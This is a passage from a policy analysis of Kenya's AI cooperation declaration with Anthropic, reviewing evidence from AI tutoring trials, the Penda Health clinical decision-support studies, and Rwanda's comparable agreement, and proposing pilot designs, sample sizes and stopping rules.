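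A few sentences in a follow-on agreement could reduce the conflict of interest. Anthropic would apply its usual publication standard to Kenyan cases, including those involving officials, and no ministry could delay or edit a report. Anthropic would send urgent election cases to the electoral commission without asking the government's permission. An independent reviewer could check a confidential list of the Kenyan cases that Anthropic had decided not to publish. The reviewer would need access to the evidence and protection from dismissal by either side. The two sides would have to appoint the reviewer well before the August 2027 election for the arrangement to be useful by then.

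## Skills training and education

Training under the Joint Declaration could serve civil servants, software developers and researchers, or teachers and their pupils. Each group needs different trainers and equipment, so a ministry would have to choose among them before it could estimate a programme's cost.

### What each group would need

Chat licences are probably the easiest part of a programme to supply to the public servants and senior decision-makers whom the July talks covered. Officials also need written rules on what they may paste into a chatbot, a trainer who understands their work, and practice on documents from their own office. A principal secretary, the top civil servant in a Kenyan ministry, needs different training because she may write few prompts herself but may have to decide whether a supplier's claim of 90% accuracy justifies a contract. An afternoon with real test results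 would prepare her for that decision better than a product demonstration.

According to Bwire, the declaration is also meant to strengthen technical skills, presumably those of software developers and researchers. They would need API credits, Claude Code accounts, decent computers and a reliable connection. They would also need experienced engineers to review their work, because Claude can write code faster than a beginner can judge it, and engineers with time to do this may be the hardest to find. Rwanda's MOU promises government developers both access and hands-on training, but no report of the Kenyan declaration mentions either.

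The reported commitment for schools is only to explore uses of AI. A classroom programme would need devices, electricity, internet access, lessons that follow the Kenyan curriculum and paid time for teachers to prepare. Pupils could not open Claude accounts, because Anthropic's consumer terms in 2025 required users to be at least 18. Somebody would have to build a service for children on the API, with its own safeguards. That service might also be subject to the Kenyan rule that certain basic-education data must go through a server in the country.

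### The ALX programme in Rwanda

The closest model for a Kenyan programme is the one that Anthropic, the Rwandan government and ALX, an African technology training company, announced on 18 November 2025. ALX provides the training and runs the programme, Anthropic pays for the use of its models, and Rwanda provides policy support and access to schools but no money (ALX, 2025).

ALX built the programme's learning assistant, Chidi, on Claude. Chidi is supposed to guide learners with questions instead of giving direct answers, an approach that Anthropic (2025) calls a "Socratic mentor". For example, if a student's program adds up a list of prices and gives the wrong total, Chidi might ask what the total is after the first price to help the student find the mistake. An ordinary chatbot would probably return corrected code. Teachers can also use Chidi to plan lessons.

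ALX planned to offer Chidi to all of its 200,000-plus students and young professionals across Africa. In Rwanda, up to 2,000 teachers and a group of civil servants were to take an ALX course called AI Career Essentials. Those who finished would receive a year of access to Claude tools, such as Claude Pro, the paid plan for individuals. When Rwanda and Anthropic signed their MOU in February 2026, Anthropic said the education agreement included 2,000 Claude Pro licences for educators and a learning assistant in eight African countries.

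Claude Pro cost $20 a month in the United States in 2025, so 2,000 licences for a year would be worth $480,000. Anthropic's actual cost may be much lower. The price matters more when the free year ends, because teachers who have come to rely on Claude for lesson plans must pay, persuade the ministry to pay, or stop using it.

Anthropic counted over 1,100 conversations and nearly 4,000 learning sessions after Chidi's launch on 4 November 2025, and said nine out of ten users reported positive experiences. ALX gave almost the same numbers but said learners had reached them within two days. Either way, 1,100 conversations is a small start for a company with 200,000 learners, and these early figures don't measure how much students learned.

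Rwanda's education minister, Joseph Nsengimana, promised to assess the pilot "based on measurable improvements" and expand what worked. The partners reported their first-year results at the end of November 2026 (Whitehead, 2026, *ALX, Anthropic and Rwanda Report First-Year Results of AI Learning Partnership*). Before copying the programme, Kenyan officials should ask the partners how many teachers finished the course, how many still use Claude, and whether their students learned more than similar students outside the programme.

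### What trials of AI tutoring have found

The most relevant early trial took place in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024. In the World Bank study *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) used a lottery to split 1,328 interested pupils at nine public secondary schools into two groups. The 657 winners could attend twelve 90-minute after-school sessions, where they worked in pairs on English topics with Microsoft Copilot, then based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Teachers supplied the opening prompt and walked around to keep pupils on task. The other 671 pupils had only their normal classes.

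On a paper test at the end, the lottery winners scored 0.31 standard deviations higher overall and about 0.24 higher in English. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread. If the average is 50 marks and the standard deviation is 15, a gain of 0.31 standard deviations is a little under 5 marks. It would move a pupil from the middle to ahead of about 62% of pupils.

De Simone and colleagues equate the overall gain with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. The figure sounds large because pupils in poorer countries typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations in a year. Five extra marks are valuable, but few parents would think of them as two years of school.

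The trial has two larger weaknesses. The lottery winners received up to 18 hours of additional supervised English practice, so the study can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of the extra time. Many pupils also missed the final test, which was taken by 64% of the winners and 50% of the others. If weaker winners stayed away more often than weaker pupils in the comparison group, the trial would overstate the benefit. De Simone and colleagues used a statistical method that allows for this and still found a positive effect, but the estimate fell to 0.16 when they left out the largest school.

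San Martin and Sajid (2025) later re-ran the study's code for the World Bank and reproduced every result. This rules out calculation errors but doesn't make up for the missing tests. The original paper also predicts gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations from a full school year, which seems very optimistic because it assumes that every extra session would help as much as the early ones did.

A newer trial in Sierra Leone controlled better for extra time. In *Teaching with Gemini*, Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI (2026) enrolled 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes at 12 schools. For eight weeks, half of the classes used the "Guided Learning" feature of Google's Gemini chatbot in half of their normal maths lessons, while the others continued as usual. Teachers in both groups had the same day of training, and each pair of pupils shared a device. The Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations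 more, enough to move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile.

Google was testing its own product, but it registered the analysis in advance and hired an outside firm to write the tests. The result is also imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.49. The AEA RCT Registry, where researchers record trials before running them, lists 1,637 pupils at the final test, which means attrition was much lower than in Nigeria.

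There is good evidence from Kenya on EIDU, a learning app that adjusts exercises to each child. EdTech Hub, a research organisation, describes a trial in Murang'a County from October 2022 to October 2023 that covered 291 schools and 1,995 pre-primary children. EIDU raised overall learning by 0.534 standard deviations. EIDU has since developed a generative AI tool that identifies gaps in a child's learning and writes 15-minute lesson plans for small groups. J-PAL's *An AI-powered Structured Pedagogy Program's Impact on Student Learning and Teacher Productivity* outlines a study of that tool, but no results appear to be public. There seems to be no published trial of a chatbot tutor in Kenyan schools.

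*One Click Away*, published in August 2026, describes a two-year trial of Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the education charity Khan Academy, in 18 middle schools in the US state of Tennessee. Pupils used it during existing remedial maths sessions, and it was set up to coach them without giving answers. The programme raised maths scores by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. That was similar to the gain from Khan Academy practice, so the chatbot may have added little.

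| Trial | Length | Sample | Gain in standard deviations | A middle pupil moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, chatbot after school | 6 weeks | 759 pupils tested | 0.31 overall, 0.24 in English | 62nd percentile overall |
| Sierra Leone, chatbot in maths lessons | 8 weeks | 1,763 pupils enrolled | 0.26 | 60th percentile |
| Kenya, adaptive exercises without a chatbot | 1 year | 1,995 children | 0.53 | 70th percentile |
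| Tennessee, chatbot with maths exercises | 2 years | 18 schools | 0.06 to 0.08 a year | 52nd or 53rd percentile |

The percentiles assume that scores follow a bell curve. The tests also differed in subject, age group and how closely they matched what the software taught, so the table can't be used to rank the products.

Better models alone probably won't close the gap between a weak programme and a strong one. In *StudentBench* (2026), a trial with 2,383 people studying for the GRE, an American graduate-school entrance test, AI tutors produced gains equivalent to those of expert human tutors. One did so at less than a nine-hundredth of the cost. But adults preparing for an exam have usually already decided to study. A 14-year-old in a crowded class may need a teacher to set the task, notice that he has stopped working and explain an English word he can't read.

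The chatbot's instructions matter too. In a Turkish experiment that De Simone and colleagues cite as a warning, pupils with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did better on practice problems but about 17% worse than their classmates on an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints largely avoided this harm. This somewhat supports Chidi's design, but it doesn't show that Chidi itself works.

Kenya could run a programme like Sierra Leone's with fewer devices by sharing them between classes. If each class of 50 uses 25 tablets for two periods a week, the same tablets can serve ten classes in 20 periods. The school would still need somebody to charge them, lock them up and take them to the right room. A phone might be enough for some subjects. In Ghana, pupils who used a maths tutor through a messaging app for an hour a week gained 0.36 standard deviations, according to De Simone and colleagues.

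### Stronger learners often gain more

A programme can raise average scores while barely helping some pupils. In Nigeria, pupils with better earlier marks and those from better-off homes gained more. In Sierra Leone, the published estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 standard deviations for a pupil who started one standard deviation above average, but only about 0.06 for one who started one standard deviation below. Teachers there mentioned weak reading and unfamiliarity with computers as obstacles.

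An earlier experiment with Kenyan small-business owners had a worse outcome for the weakest performers. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, first released in 2023, Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly gave 640 entrepreneurs either a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp or a standard business guide. Over five months, the adviser had no effect on average revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses were doing well at the start improved by about 15%, while those whose businesses were doing badly did about 8% worse than similar owners without the adviser.

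The researchers first suspected that struggling owners had asked about harder problems. In a later version of the paper, they found that the two groups had asked similar questions and received similar advice, and they attributed the difference to which suggestions the owners chose and how they carried them out. This seems plausible. A chatbot may offer a shopkeeper five ideas, including a price cut that would make her sell at a loss. She will reject the cut if she knows her margins, but may try it if she doesn't.

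GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one might ask about margins before giving advice. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how well today's Claude would advise businesses. The experiment's lesson for training still holds, because people still have to choose which suggestions to follow. A course that teaches officials only to write better prompts could make the least experienced more confident without improving their judgement. Trainers should spend much of the time on answers that look good but are wrong for the case, and offer extra help to people who fail to spot them.

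### Kenya's existing courses

Kenyan officials can already take AI courses. UNESCO and the University of Oxford launched an online course on AI and digital transformation in government in November 2025, and the Kenya School of Government delivers it to senior officials. The course has a target of 20,000 public officials, according to the Joint SDG Fund, a UN fund that supports it. UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union have added more practical training.

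The evidence of results so far comes from participants' accounts. In the Joint SDG Fund's *Kenya Accelerates Governance-Led AI Transformation* (2026), an auditor at the Kenya Roads Board describes stronger checks on data quality, and an agricultural officer in Kisii County describes using digital tools to register farmers for subsidies and identify pests. The fund chose whom to quote, so the accounts don't show what a typical participant can do.

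In June 2026, the Kenyan government expanded its partnership with Microsoft to provide AI and digital skills training in all 47 counties, according to Whitehead's (2026) *Kenya Expands Microsoft Partnership to Scale AI and Digital Skills Training*. Microsoft has described the country's AI efforts as fragmented and presented the Kenya AI Skilling Alliance as a way to coordinate them. The alliance is meant to bring together government, universities, companies and charities. Google's *Empowering African students and teachers with AI* describes a partnership with UNICEF that aims to give AI tools and training to millions of teachers and students in Kenya and three other countries.

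Another introductory course from Anthropic would therefore add little. An offer as large as Rwanda's would reach 2,000 teachers, less than 1% of those in Kenya's public schools. Anthropic could be more useful by training staff at the Kenya School of Government and the teacher colleges, who could then teach thousands of others. It has some experience with teachers. More than 530 educators attended its first training series with Teach For All, an international network of teaching organisations, and it gives some participants Claude Pro and monthly meetings with its staff.

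Anthropic's clearest advantage is its knowledge of Claude. Its engineers could spend a few weeks with government programmers on a system that a ministry already wants to fix, which a general online course can't offer. Anthropic could also give EIDU or another Kenyan education company free API credits for a trial in local schools, with an outside researcher in charge of the results. Any teaching materials should belong to the Kenyan institution and work with other companies' models. Lessons on checking an answer against its source would carry over more easily than instructions for using Claude's interface, which would soon be out of date.

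### Measuring what people can do

A ministry could learn much more from a short practical test than from attendance figures, which providers like because they are easy to collect and can only rise. Before a course for officials, trainers could take a two-page briefing drafted by Claude, plant five errors in it, such as an outdated budget figure or a law that doesn't exist, and count how many each official found in half an hour. They would repeat the exercise with a new briefing three months after the course.

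If more people apply than the course can take, a lottery for places makes the comparison fair, and those who lose can attend six months later. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of 0.2 standard deviations, is:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 392

About 800 applicants for 400 places would therefore be enough. A trial that assigned whole school classes would need more pupils, because classmates share a teacher and tend to get similar results.

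The ministry should evaluate the training of programmers over a longer period. A year after the training, it should check whether the software the programmers built still runs and whether ministry staff can repair a fault without calling Anthropic. It should also count how many of the trained programmers still work for the government, since the best may leave for better pay. Those who leave might still help the Kenyan economy, but the ministry would have to train their replacements.

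Pupils should take a paper test without AI at the end of the programme, as they did in Nigeria, and another a term later to check whether any gains last. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), access to AI raised college students' scores by 7.2 percentage points after one study session. The estimated gain on a later test was 3.9 points, but the estimates were too imprecise to prove a decline. The students with AI didn't rate their knowledge any higher, so a feedback form would not have shown the improvement. Kenyan schools should publish the results for the weakest third of pupils separately, because a programme can raise the average without helping them.

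## Health care

The Joint Declaration lists health as an area of cooperation, and health was one of the priorities in July. Neither Kenya nor Anthropic appears to have announced a health programme since then, or named a clinic, a disease or a tool. On 21 November 2026 the Ministry of Health was still exploring how AI might improve clinical decisions, diagnosis and disease surveillance, according to its press release *PS Oluga Explores Opportunities for AI in Healthcare Delivery* (2026).

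In the week of the signing, Anthropic and the medical information platform OpenEvidence announced free medical AI for doctors in more than 100 lower-income countries, according to the Thai news site PostToday (2026), which cites Reuters. It is unclear whether Kenya is included. If the offer covers only doctors, it would exclude the clinical officers who provide most of Kenya's primary care.

Kenya has unusually good evidence on AI in clinics, but the main studies tested a tool built on an OpenAI model.

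### How the software checks a clinician's work

Clinical decision support is software that advises a clinician about a particular patient during the visit. Older systems follow fixed rules, such as reminding the clinician to order a malaria test before prescribing malaria drugs. A language model can also read ordinary notes, so it can comment on problems that nobody wrote a rule for.

The best-studied example is AI Consult, which Penda Health developed for its 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship and often has no senior colleague to ask.

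When the officer finishes a section of the electronic record, the program sends the notes, without the patient's name, and a summary of treatment guidelines to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A coloured signal comes back in about three seconds. Green means no concern. Yellow means there is advice, which the officer can open or ignore. Red means there is a warning that she must acknowledge before continuing, though she can still reject the advice. If she changes the prescription, the model checks the new one.

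NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes the case of a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer, thought he had a cold until the tool displayed a yellow box prompting her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. The model had only flagged the heart rate in his record. Njeri had to listen to his heart, recognise the sound and have a specialist to refer him to.

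### What can go wrong

The model can use only what somebody has typed. If nobody records that a woman is pregnant, it can't warn that a drug is unsafe for her.

AI Consult can also misread what clinicians enter. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 Penda visits from 2024, when clinicians opened an earlier version of the tool by pressing a button. The model invented or misread something in 3.4% of visits. It once expanded "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, which the reviewers counted as an error given Nairobi's altitude. When its advice was unsuitable, this was often because it suggested tests the clinics couldn't do or drugs that weren't on their lists.

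The reviewers judged the advice potentially harmful in 115 visits (7.8%), most often because it recommended an unsuitable medicine, but found no patient who came to harm as a result. Clinicians adopted at least part of the harmful advice in 58% of those cases, but acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice. In many of the most serious cases, the model's advice supported a mistake the clinician had already made, so she could follow it without changing anything. This may explain part of the gap, which may not be entirely due to clinicians trusting harmful advice too much and neglecting beneficial advice.

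Language is another weak point. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* put questions from Rwandan community health workers to five models, and one of them, Meditron-70B, could not answer in Kinyarwanda. Stronger models do much better. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* cites a Rwandan test in which leading models lost only 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale in Kinyarwanda and still outscored local clinicians. However, that test used written cases. In a real clinic, a patient may describe her pain in Kikuyu to an officer who writes in English, and any details lost in translation would not reach the model. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) sets out a Rwandan study based on recordings of real consultations, which could help measure such losses.

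### The 2025 study at Penda

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits at 15 Penda clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic the new, automatic version of AI Consult. Some clinicians left before the start, so 57 had the tool and 49 did not. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579.

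A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. From March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions. In absolute terms, the paper reports one diagnostic error avoided for every 18.1 visits, or about 5.5 fewer visits with a diagnostic error per 100.

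| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits with an error, without the tool | Visits with an error, with the tool | Fewer per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking and examination | 32% | 28% | 19% | 8.8 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 35% | 31% | 3.6 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 35% | 29% | 5.5 |
| Treatment | 13% | 57% | 49% | 7.2 |

The two columns of error rates are approximations calculated from the published reductions. They suggest that errors were common, so the tool had many to correct, and that about half of visits still had a treatment error when clinicians used the tool.

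In the first month, clinicians with the tool left almost as many red warnings unresolved as colleagues for whom the model ran in the background without showing its warnings. They also made only 4% fewer treatment errors, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Penda then appointed a respected clinician in each clinic to coach the others, told clinicians how they ranked against their peers and praised those who used the tool well. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the other group.

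Patients in the AI group did not clearly do better. About 39% of patients answered a call eight days after their visit. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Such calls are also a poor measure of the quality of care. Patients given inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere, perhaps because they had got the drugs they wanted.

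Penda staff filed twelve safety reports during the study, and Korom and colleagues found none in which the model's advice caused harm. The reports included one death in each group. The model had raised red alerts in both cases, but one clinician was in the group that couldn't see them, and it is unclear whether the other clinician saw them.

OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the notes. Several authors worked for OpenAI and most of the others for Penda. Random assignment and blind rating limit how much these interests could have distorted the result. The raters saw only the notes, which is a larger problem. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 by the end, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. The raters also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error.

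### A trial that followed the patients

The next trial at Penda made patients' health its main measure. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reported the results in Nature Medicine in June 2026. The team randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Researchers who didn't know the group assignments called the patients after three and fourteen days. Kenyan family physicians then decided which patients had "treatment failure", which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or dying.

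Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups; Zimmerman, for example, supplied 23% of the AI patients but 9% of the others. NPR reported the adjusted figure as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which obscures the slightly higher raw count in the AI group.

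The tool might have prevented as many as 13 failures per 1,000 patients or caused as many as one. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for software that only gives advice. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients. The result therefore rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

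The notes improved again. In 2,000 visits that the family physicians reviewed, clinicians with AI Consult were more likely to record a suitable diagnosis and treatment plan. But they were no better at prescribing antibiotics to patients with fever, treating high blood pressure or diagnosing malnutrition. The physicians also checked 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. The physicians thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

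OpenAI had less influence over this trial. The Gates Foundation paid for it and PATH, a global health charity, sponsored it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice to develop the tool, but had no role in the research. Two authors held stock options in Penda.

### Judging the plan against the patient in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better notes mean better care, working with 21 community health workers at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan, received comments from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then saw the same patient independently, treated them and compared the two plans without being told which was which. The study covered 660 visits, 491 of them after the researchers fixed an error in the order of the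 plans.

The health workers said the tool had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. But the physicians who had met the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. The revised plans omitted a needed medicine 2.5 percentage points less often. The model also led health workers to order fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, without detecting more disease.

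Senior physicians who read only the notes for 59 selected patients found that the share of plans with errors was 16 percentage points lower among the revised plans, while the physicians on site saw no clear improvement for the same patients. Abaluck and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The senior physicians may have better understood its long-term dangers, or the physicians on site may have known that some patients would not keep taking their pills.

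This is a good reason to be cautious about the fall in errors at Penda, which is also based on notes. It doesn't disprove that result, because the Nigerian health workers had less training than Penda's clinical officers, used a prototype and had no coaching like Penda's. The Nigerian workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were barely better than chance at choosing the useful ones. Requiring a human to approve all advice offers little protection if the human can't tell good advice from bad.

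### Using Claude in a public clinic

AI Consult could run on Claude with modest changes, because it consists of a general model, written instructions and a connection to the patient's record. A current Claude model would probably misread fewer notes and miss fewer problems than GPT-4o, which is now an old model. That might not help patients much, because the physicians in the randomised trial already considered most red alerts sound, but clinicians often didn't follow them.

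Penda's results may not hold for a different model. Claude might raise red alerts more readily than GPT-4o, and clinicians who see too many warnings soon stop reading them. Penda also chose a fast model because advice is awkward to use if it arrives after the clinician has explained the plan to the patient. A slower Claude model might therefore be less useful even if it gave better answers.

Moving to public clinics is a bigger change than moving to Claude. Penda has had electronic records since 2017, has laboratories and pharmacies on site and regularly audits its clinicians. A public dispensary that keeps paper registers would need computers, reliable power and a connection to use the model. It would also need to be able to do any blood test the model recommended. Public clinics may have more errors to correct, so the benefit could be larger than at Penda, but they may also be less able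 to act on the advice.

A ministry also cannot count on the medical-device regulator to check a tool like AI Consult. Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board decided that the tool fell outside its remit, according to Agweyu and colleagues' account of the trial. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital, told NPR that "even AI that's approved can still cause harm, so oversight has to stay active." A follow-on agreement on health would have to create that oversight itself.

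### What a sound pilot would need

The Ministry of Health could begin testing Claude without involving patients. The trial's researchers have published AI Consult's instructions and promised to release de-identified notes and expert ratings from 2,000 visits within a year of publication. Kenyan physicians could grade Claude's advice on those notes. Penda and its software supplier also rent out a demonstration copy of the system for a $700 set-up fee and up to $500 a month.

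The next step would be to run Claude in a few public clinics for a month or two with its alerts hidden from clinicians, once the ministry had settled the legal questions about patient data. The ministry would learn how often Claude raises an alert, how often notes have too little detail to use, and how often the connection fails. Somebody would need to read the red alerts the same day, because one patient who died in the 2025 study was a young adult with chest pain whose hidden alerts might have led to closer examination if clinicians had seen them.

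A full pilot needs a comparison group. Many public clinics have only one or two clinicians, so the ministry should assign whole clinics by lot, with half getting the tool at the start and the other half after a year. Both groups should get the same computers, training and coaching, because these may improve care without any AI. Before Penda used language models, it introduced rule-based reminders along with other efforts to improve quality, and its clinicians' adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year.

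The main measure should be a health outcome that is common and hard to argue about. Blood pressure is a good candidate. In the randomised trial, only about a fifth of patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure started treatment, and the tool didn't change that, so the pilot would need alerts written for the purpose. Measuring the patients again after six months would also help to settle the kind of disagreement that arose between the Nigerian physicians. Suppose that 30% of patients normally have their blood pressure under control by then, and the ministry hopes for 40%. With the same error risks as in the calculation for training courses, the number of patients needed in each group is:

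(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.60) / 0.10² ≈ 353

As with school classes, randomizing whole clinics requires more patients than randomizing individual patients. With 20 patients per clinic and a typical correlation of 0.05 between the results of patients at the same clinic, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to about 690 patients at 35 clinics in each group. A trial at 70 clinics is a serious undertaking, but far more manageable than one with 139,000 patients.

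Staff should be able to report an incident or near miss in a few minutes, without fear of blame. The randomised trial is a good example, as its researchers reported every death and hospital admission to an independent safety board within 48 hours, and the board held an early review after the first 1,000 patients. Physicians should also check a random sample of visits with green signals, because there is no alert to report when the model misses a danger.

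The cost per visit should include much more than Anthropic's fee. GPT-4o cost about 4 cents per patient in the trial, and patients in the AI group used about 15 cents less worth of antibiotics. But in the 2025 study, visits took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. If an hour of a clinical officer's time costs a county $5, the extra 3.4 minutes cost 28 cents, seven times the price of the model. The later trial found a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time may be avoidable. Computers, coaching and safety reviews would add to the cost.

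The ministry and Anthropic should agree on a stopping rule before the first patient enrols, and an independent board should apply it. The board should pause the pilot after one serious injury that probably resulted from the model's advice, and keep it paused until it has investigated. The board also needs a limit for less serious problems. In the randomised trial, physicians judged about 4% of red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. At that rate, reviewers who check 200 red alerts a month should expect about eight such alerts. Sixteen or more would occur by chance in only about one month in a hundred, so the board could reasonably switch the tool off at that point and look for the cause.

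The rule should also cover a tool that is harmless but useless. If blood pressure control is no better after a year, the ministry should end the programme and spend the money on something else, even if the clinicians like the software, as the health workers in Kano liked theirs.

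## Public services and dependence on a foreign supplier

A government might also connect Claude to services other than health. Rwanda has planned such work across several ministries under a memorandum of understanding (MOU) it signed with Anthropic in February 2026, seven months before Kenya signed its declaration. The MOU is the best available guide to what a Kenyan follow-on agreement might contain. Its critics mostly worry about what happens when a government comes to depend on a company it can't control, and that concern applies to Kenya too.

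### What Rwanda agreed

Rwanda's three-year MOU with Anthropic was the company's first with an African government to cover several sectors. Anthropic promised to support Rwanda's efforts to eliminate cervical cancer and reduce malaria and maternal deaths. Programmers across government get Claude, Claude Code, hands-on training and prepaid API credits. The MOU also incorporates the earlier education agreement with ALX. *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, adds technical support for the programmers and lists reducing newborn deaths among the health goals.

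The terms for programmers are the most concrete because they name products, but neither side has published the number of programmers, the value of the credits or the institutions that will receive them. The health terms include goals but not what Anthropic will do to help reach them. Eliminating cervical cancer requires vaccinating girls, screening women and treating those who need it. Claude could help officials find women in a register who are overdue for screening and draft reminders in Kinyarwanda, but it could do little about a shortage of nurses.

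Rwanda wants to reach the World Health Organization's cervical cancer goal by 2027, three years early, according to *Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda's Government* (Sofi, 2026). Even if it succeeds, it will be hard to establish how much Claude contributed, because Rwanda has been vaccinating girls since 2011 against the virus that causes most cases.

Little is publicly known about what Anthropic has delivered. The only progress report appears to be the first-year account of the ALX programme that Whitehead covered in November, and that programme began before the MOU. There seem to be no public figures on how many health tools are in use, how many programmers have access to Claude Code or how many credits have been spent. Work may well be under way, and Kenyan officials could ask their counterparts in Kigali about it.

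Rwanda has meanwhile created an institution that could manage such agreements. The Cabinet approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency in June 2026, and President Paul Kagame appointed three senior officials to it on 27 October, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). One of them, Olivier Twagirayezu, had run the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub. When the Cabinet approved the agency, allAfrica reported that it was supposed to speed up AI adoption and help govern AI. Those duties could conflict when a popular product fails a test. Still, a Rwandan ministry should soon have one office to ask about an AI contract, while a Kenyan ministry has two coordinating offices, a Cabinet committee and the ICT ministry.

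### How Kenya's declaration differs

The table compares what Anthropic and Rwanda have announced with the terms Capital FM reported for Kenya.

| Point | Rwanda's MOU | Kenya's Joint Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Three years | None reported |
| Lead offices | Ministry of ICT and Innovation | Office of the Prime Cabinet Secretary and the foreign ministry |
| Health | Cervical cancer, malaria, maternal and newborn deaths | "Locally relevant" uses |
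| Government programmers | Claude, Claude Code, training, API credits, technical support | Public-sector applications, with no product named |
| Education | 2,000 Claude Pro licences, AI training for officials, a learning assistant | "Locally relevant" uses |
| Research | Not mentioned | An area of cooperation |
| Safety and evaluation | Not mentioned as an area | An area of cooperation |
| Government data | Not mentioned | Kenyan law applies |
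| Legal force | Non-binding, according to Sofi | Apparently non-binding |
| Full text | Apparently unpublished | Apparently unpublished |

Rwanda secured more products than Kenya, including Claude Code accounts for programmers. Kenya's partnership does not yet promise programmers anything specific, but it contains more principles, which give Kenyan ministries a stronger basis for insisting on testing and compliance with local data law.

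Rwanda announced a working education programme in November 2025 and signed the broader MOU three months later, whereas Kenya signed the broad document first. Kenya can therefore write rules before officials get used to a product, but without any experience of how the company behaves as a supplier. Kenya could sensibly ask for Rwanda's package of tools and training, with figures attached, under the terms on data and evaluation in its own document.

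### What programmers and officials could do with Claude

Much of the useful work would be routine, such as updating software when regulations change. Suppose the government changes the formula for the penalty that the national business registry charges companies for filing their annual returns late. The old formula may appear in six places in software that three contractors wrote. A programmer could ask Claude Code to find all six, write tests using sample companies and propose the changes. She would check the tests against the new regulation, run everything on a copy of the system filled with invented records, and have a colleague approve the result. Claude Code should never have the password to the live database, because a mistaken command there could delete real companies' records.

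An official without programming skills could use a chat account to turn a circular into plain Swahili or to extract figures from a scanned report. Sorting 600 public comments on a draft regulation would be harder, but Claude could group them by subject in minutes, leaving the official more time to read them. She would need to read a sample from each group and every comment that Claude could not easily group, because the most valuable objection may come from only one person. A court reviewing the public participation might not accept a machine's summary as proof that officials had considered what people wrote.

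The registry could also put an assistant on its website to answer company owners' questions. This would probably save the most staff time, but it's the riskiest of these uses because no official reads the answer before somebody acts on it.

### Who answers for a wrong output

Suppose the assistant tells a shop owner that her company's annual return is due in March, when it is due in January. She files late and the registry charges her a penalty. In her view, the registry gave her the wrong date. Article 47 of Kenya's constitution entitles her to fair administrative action, and a 2015 Act lets her ask for written reasons for the penalty and challenge it in court.

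The registry would be unwise to blame the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling doesn't bind Kenyan courts, but they would have even less reason to accept that argument from a public body.

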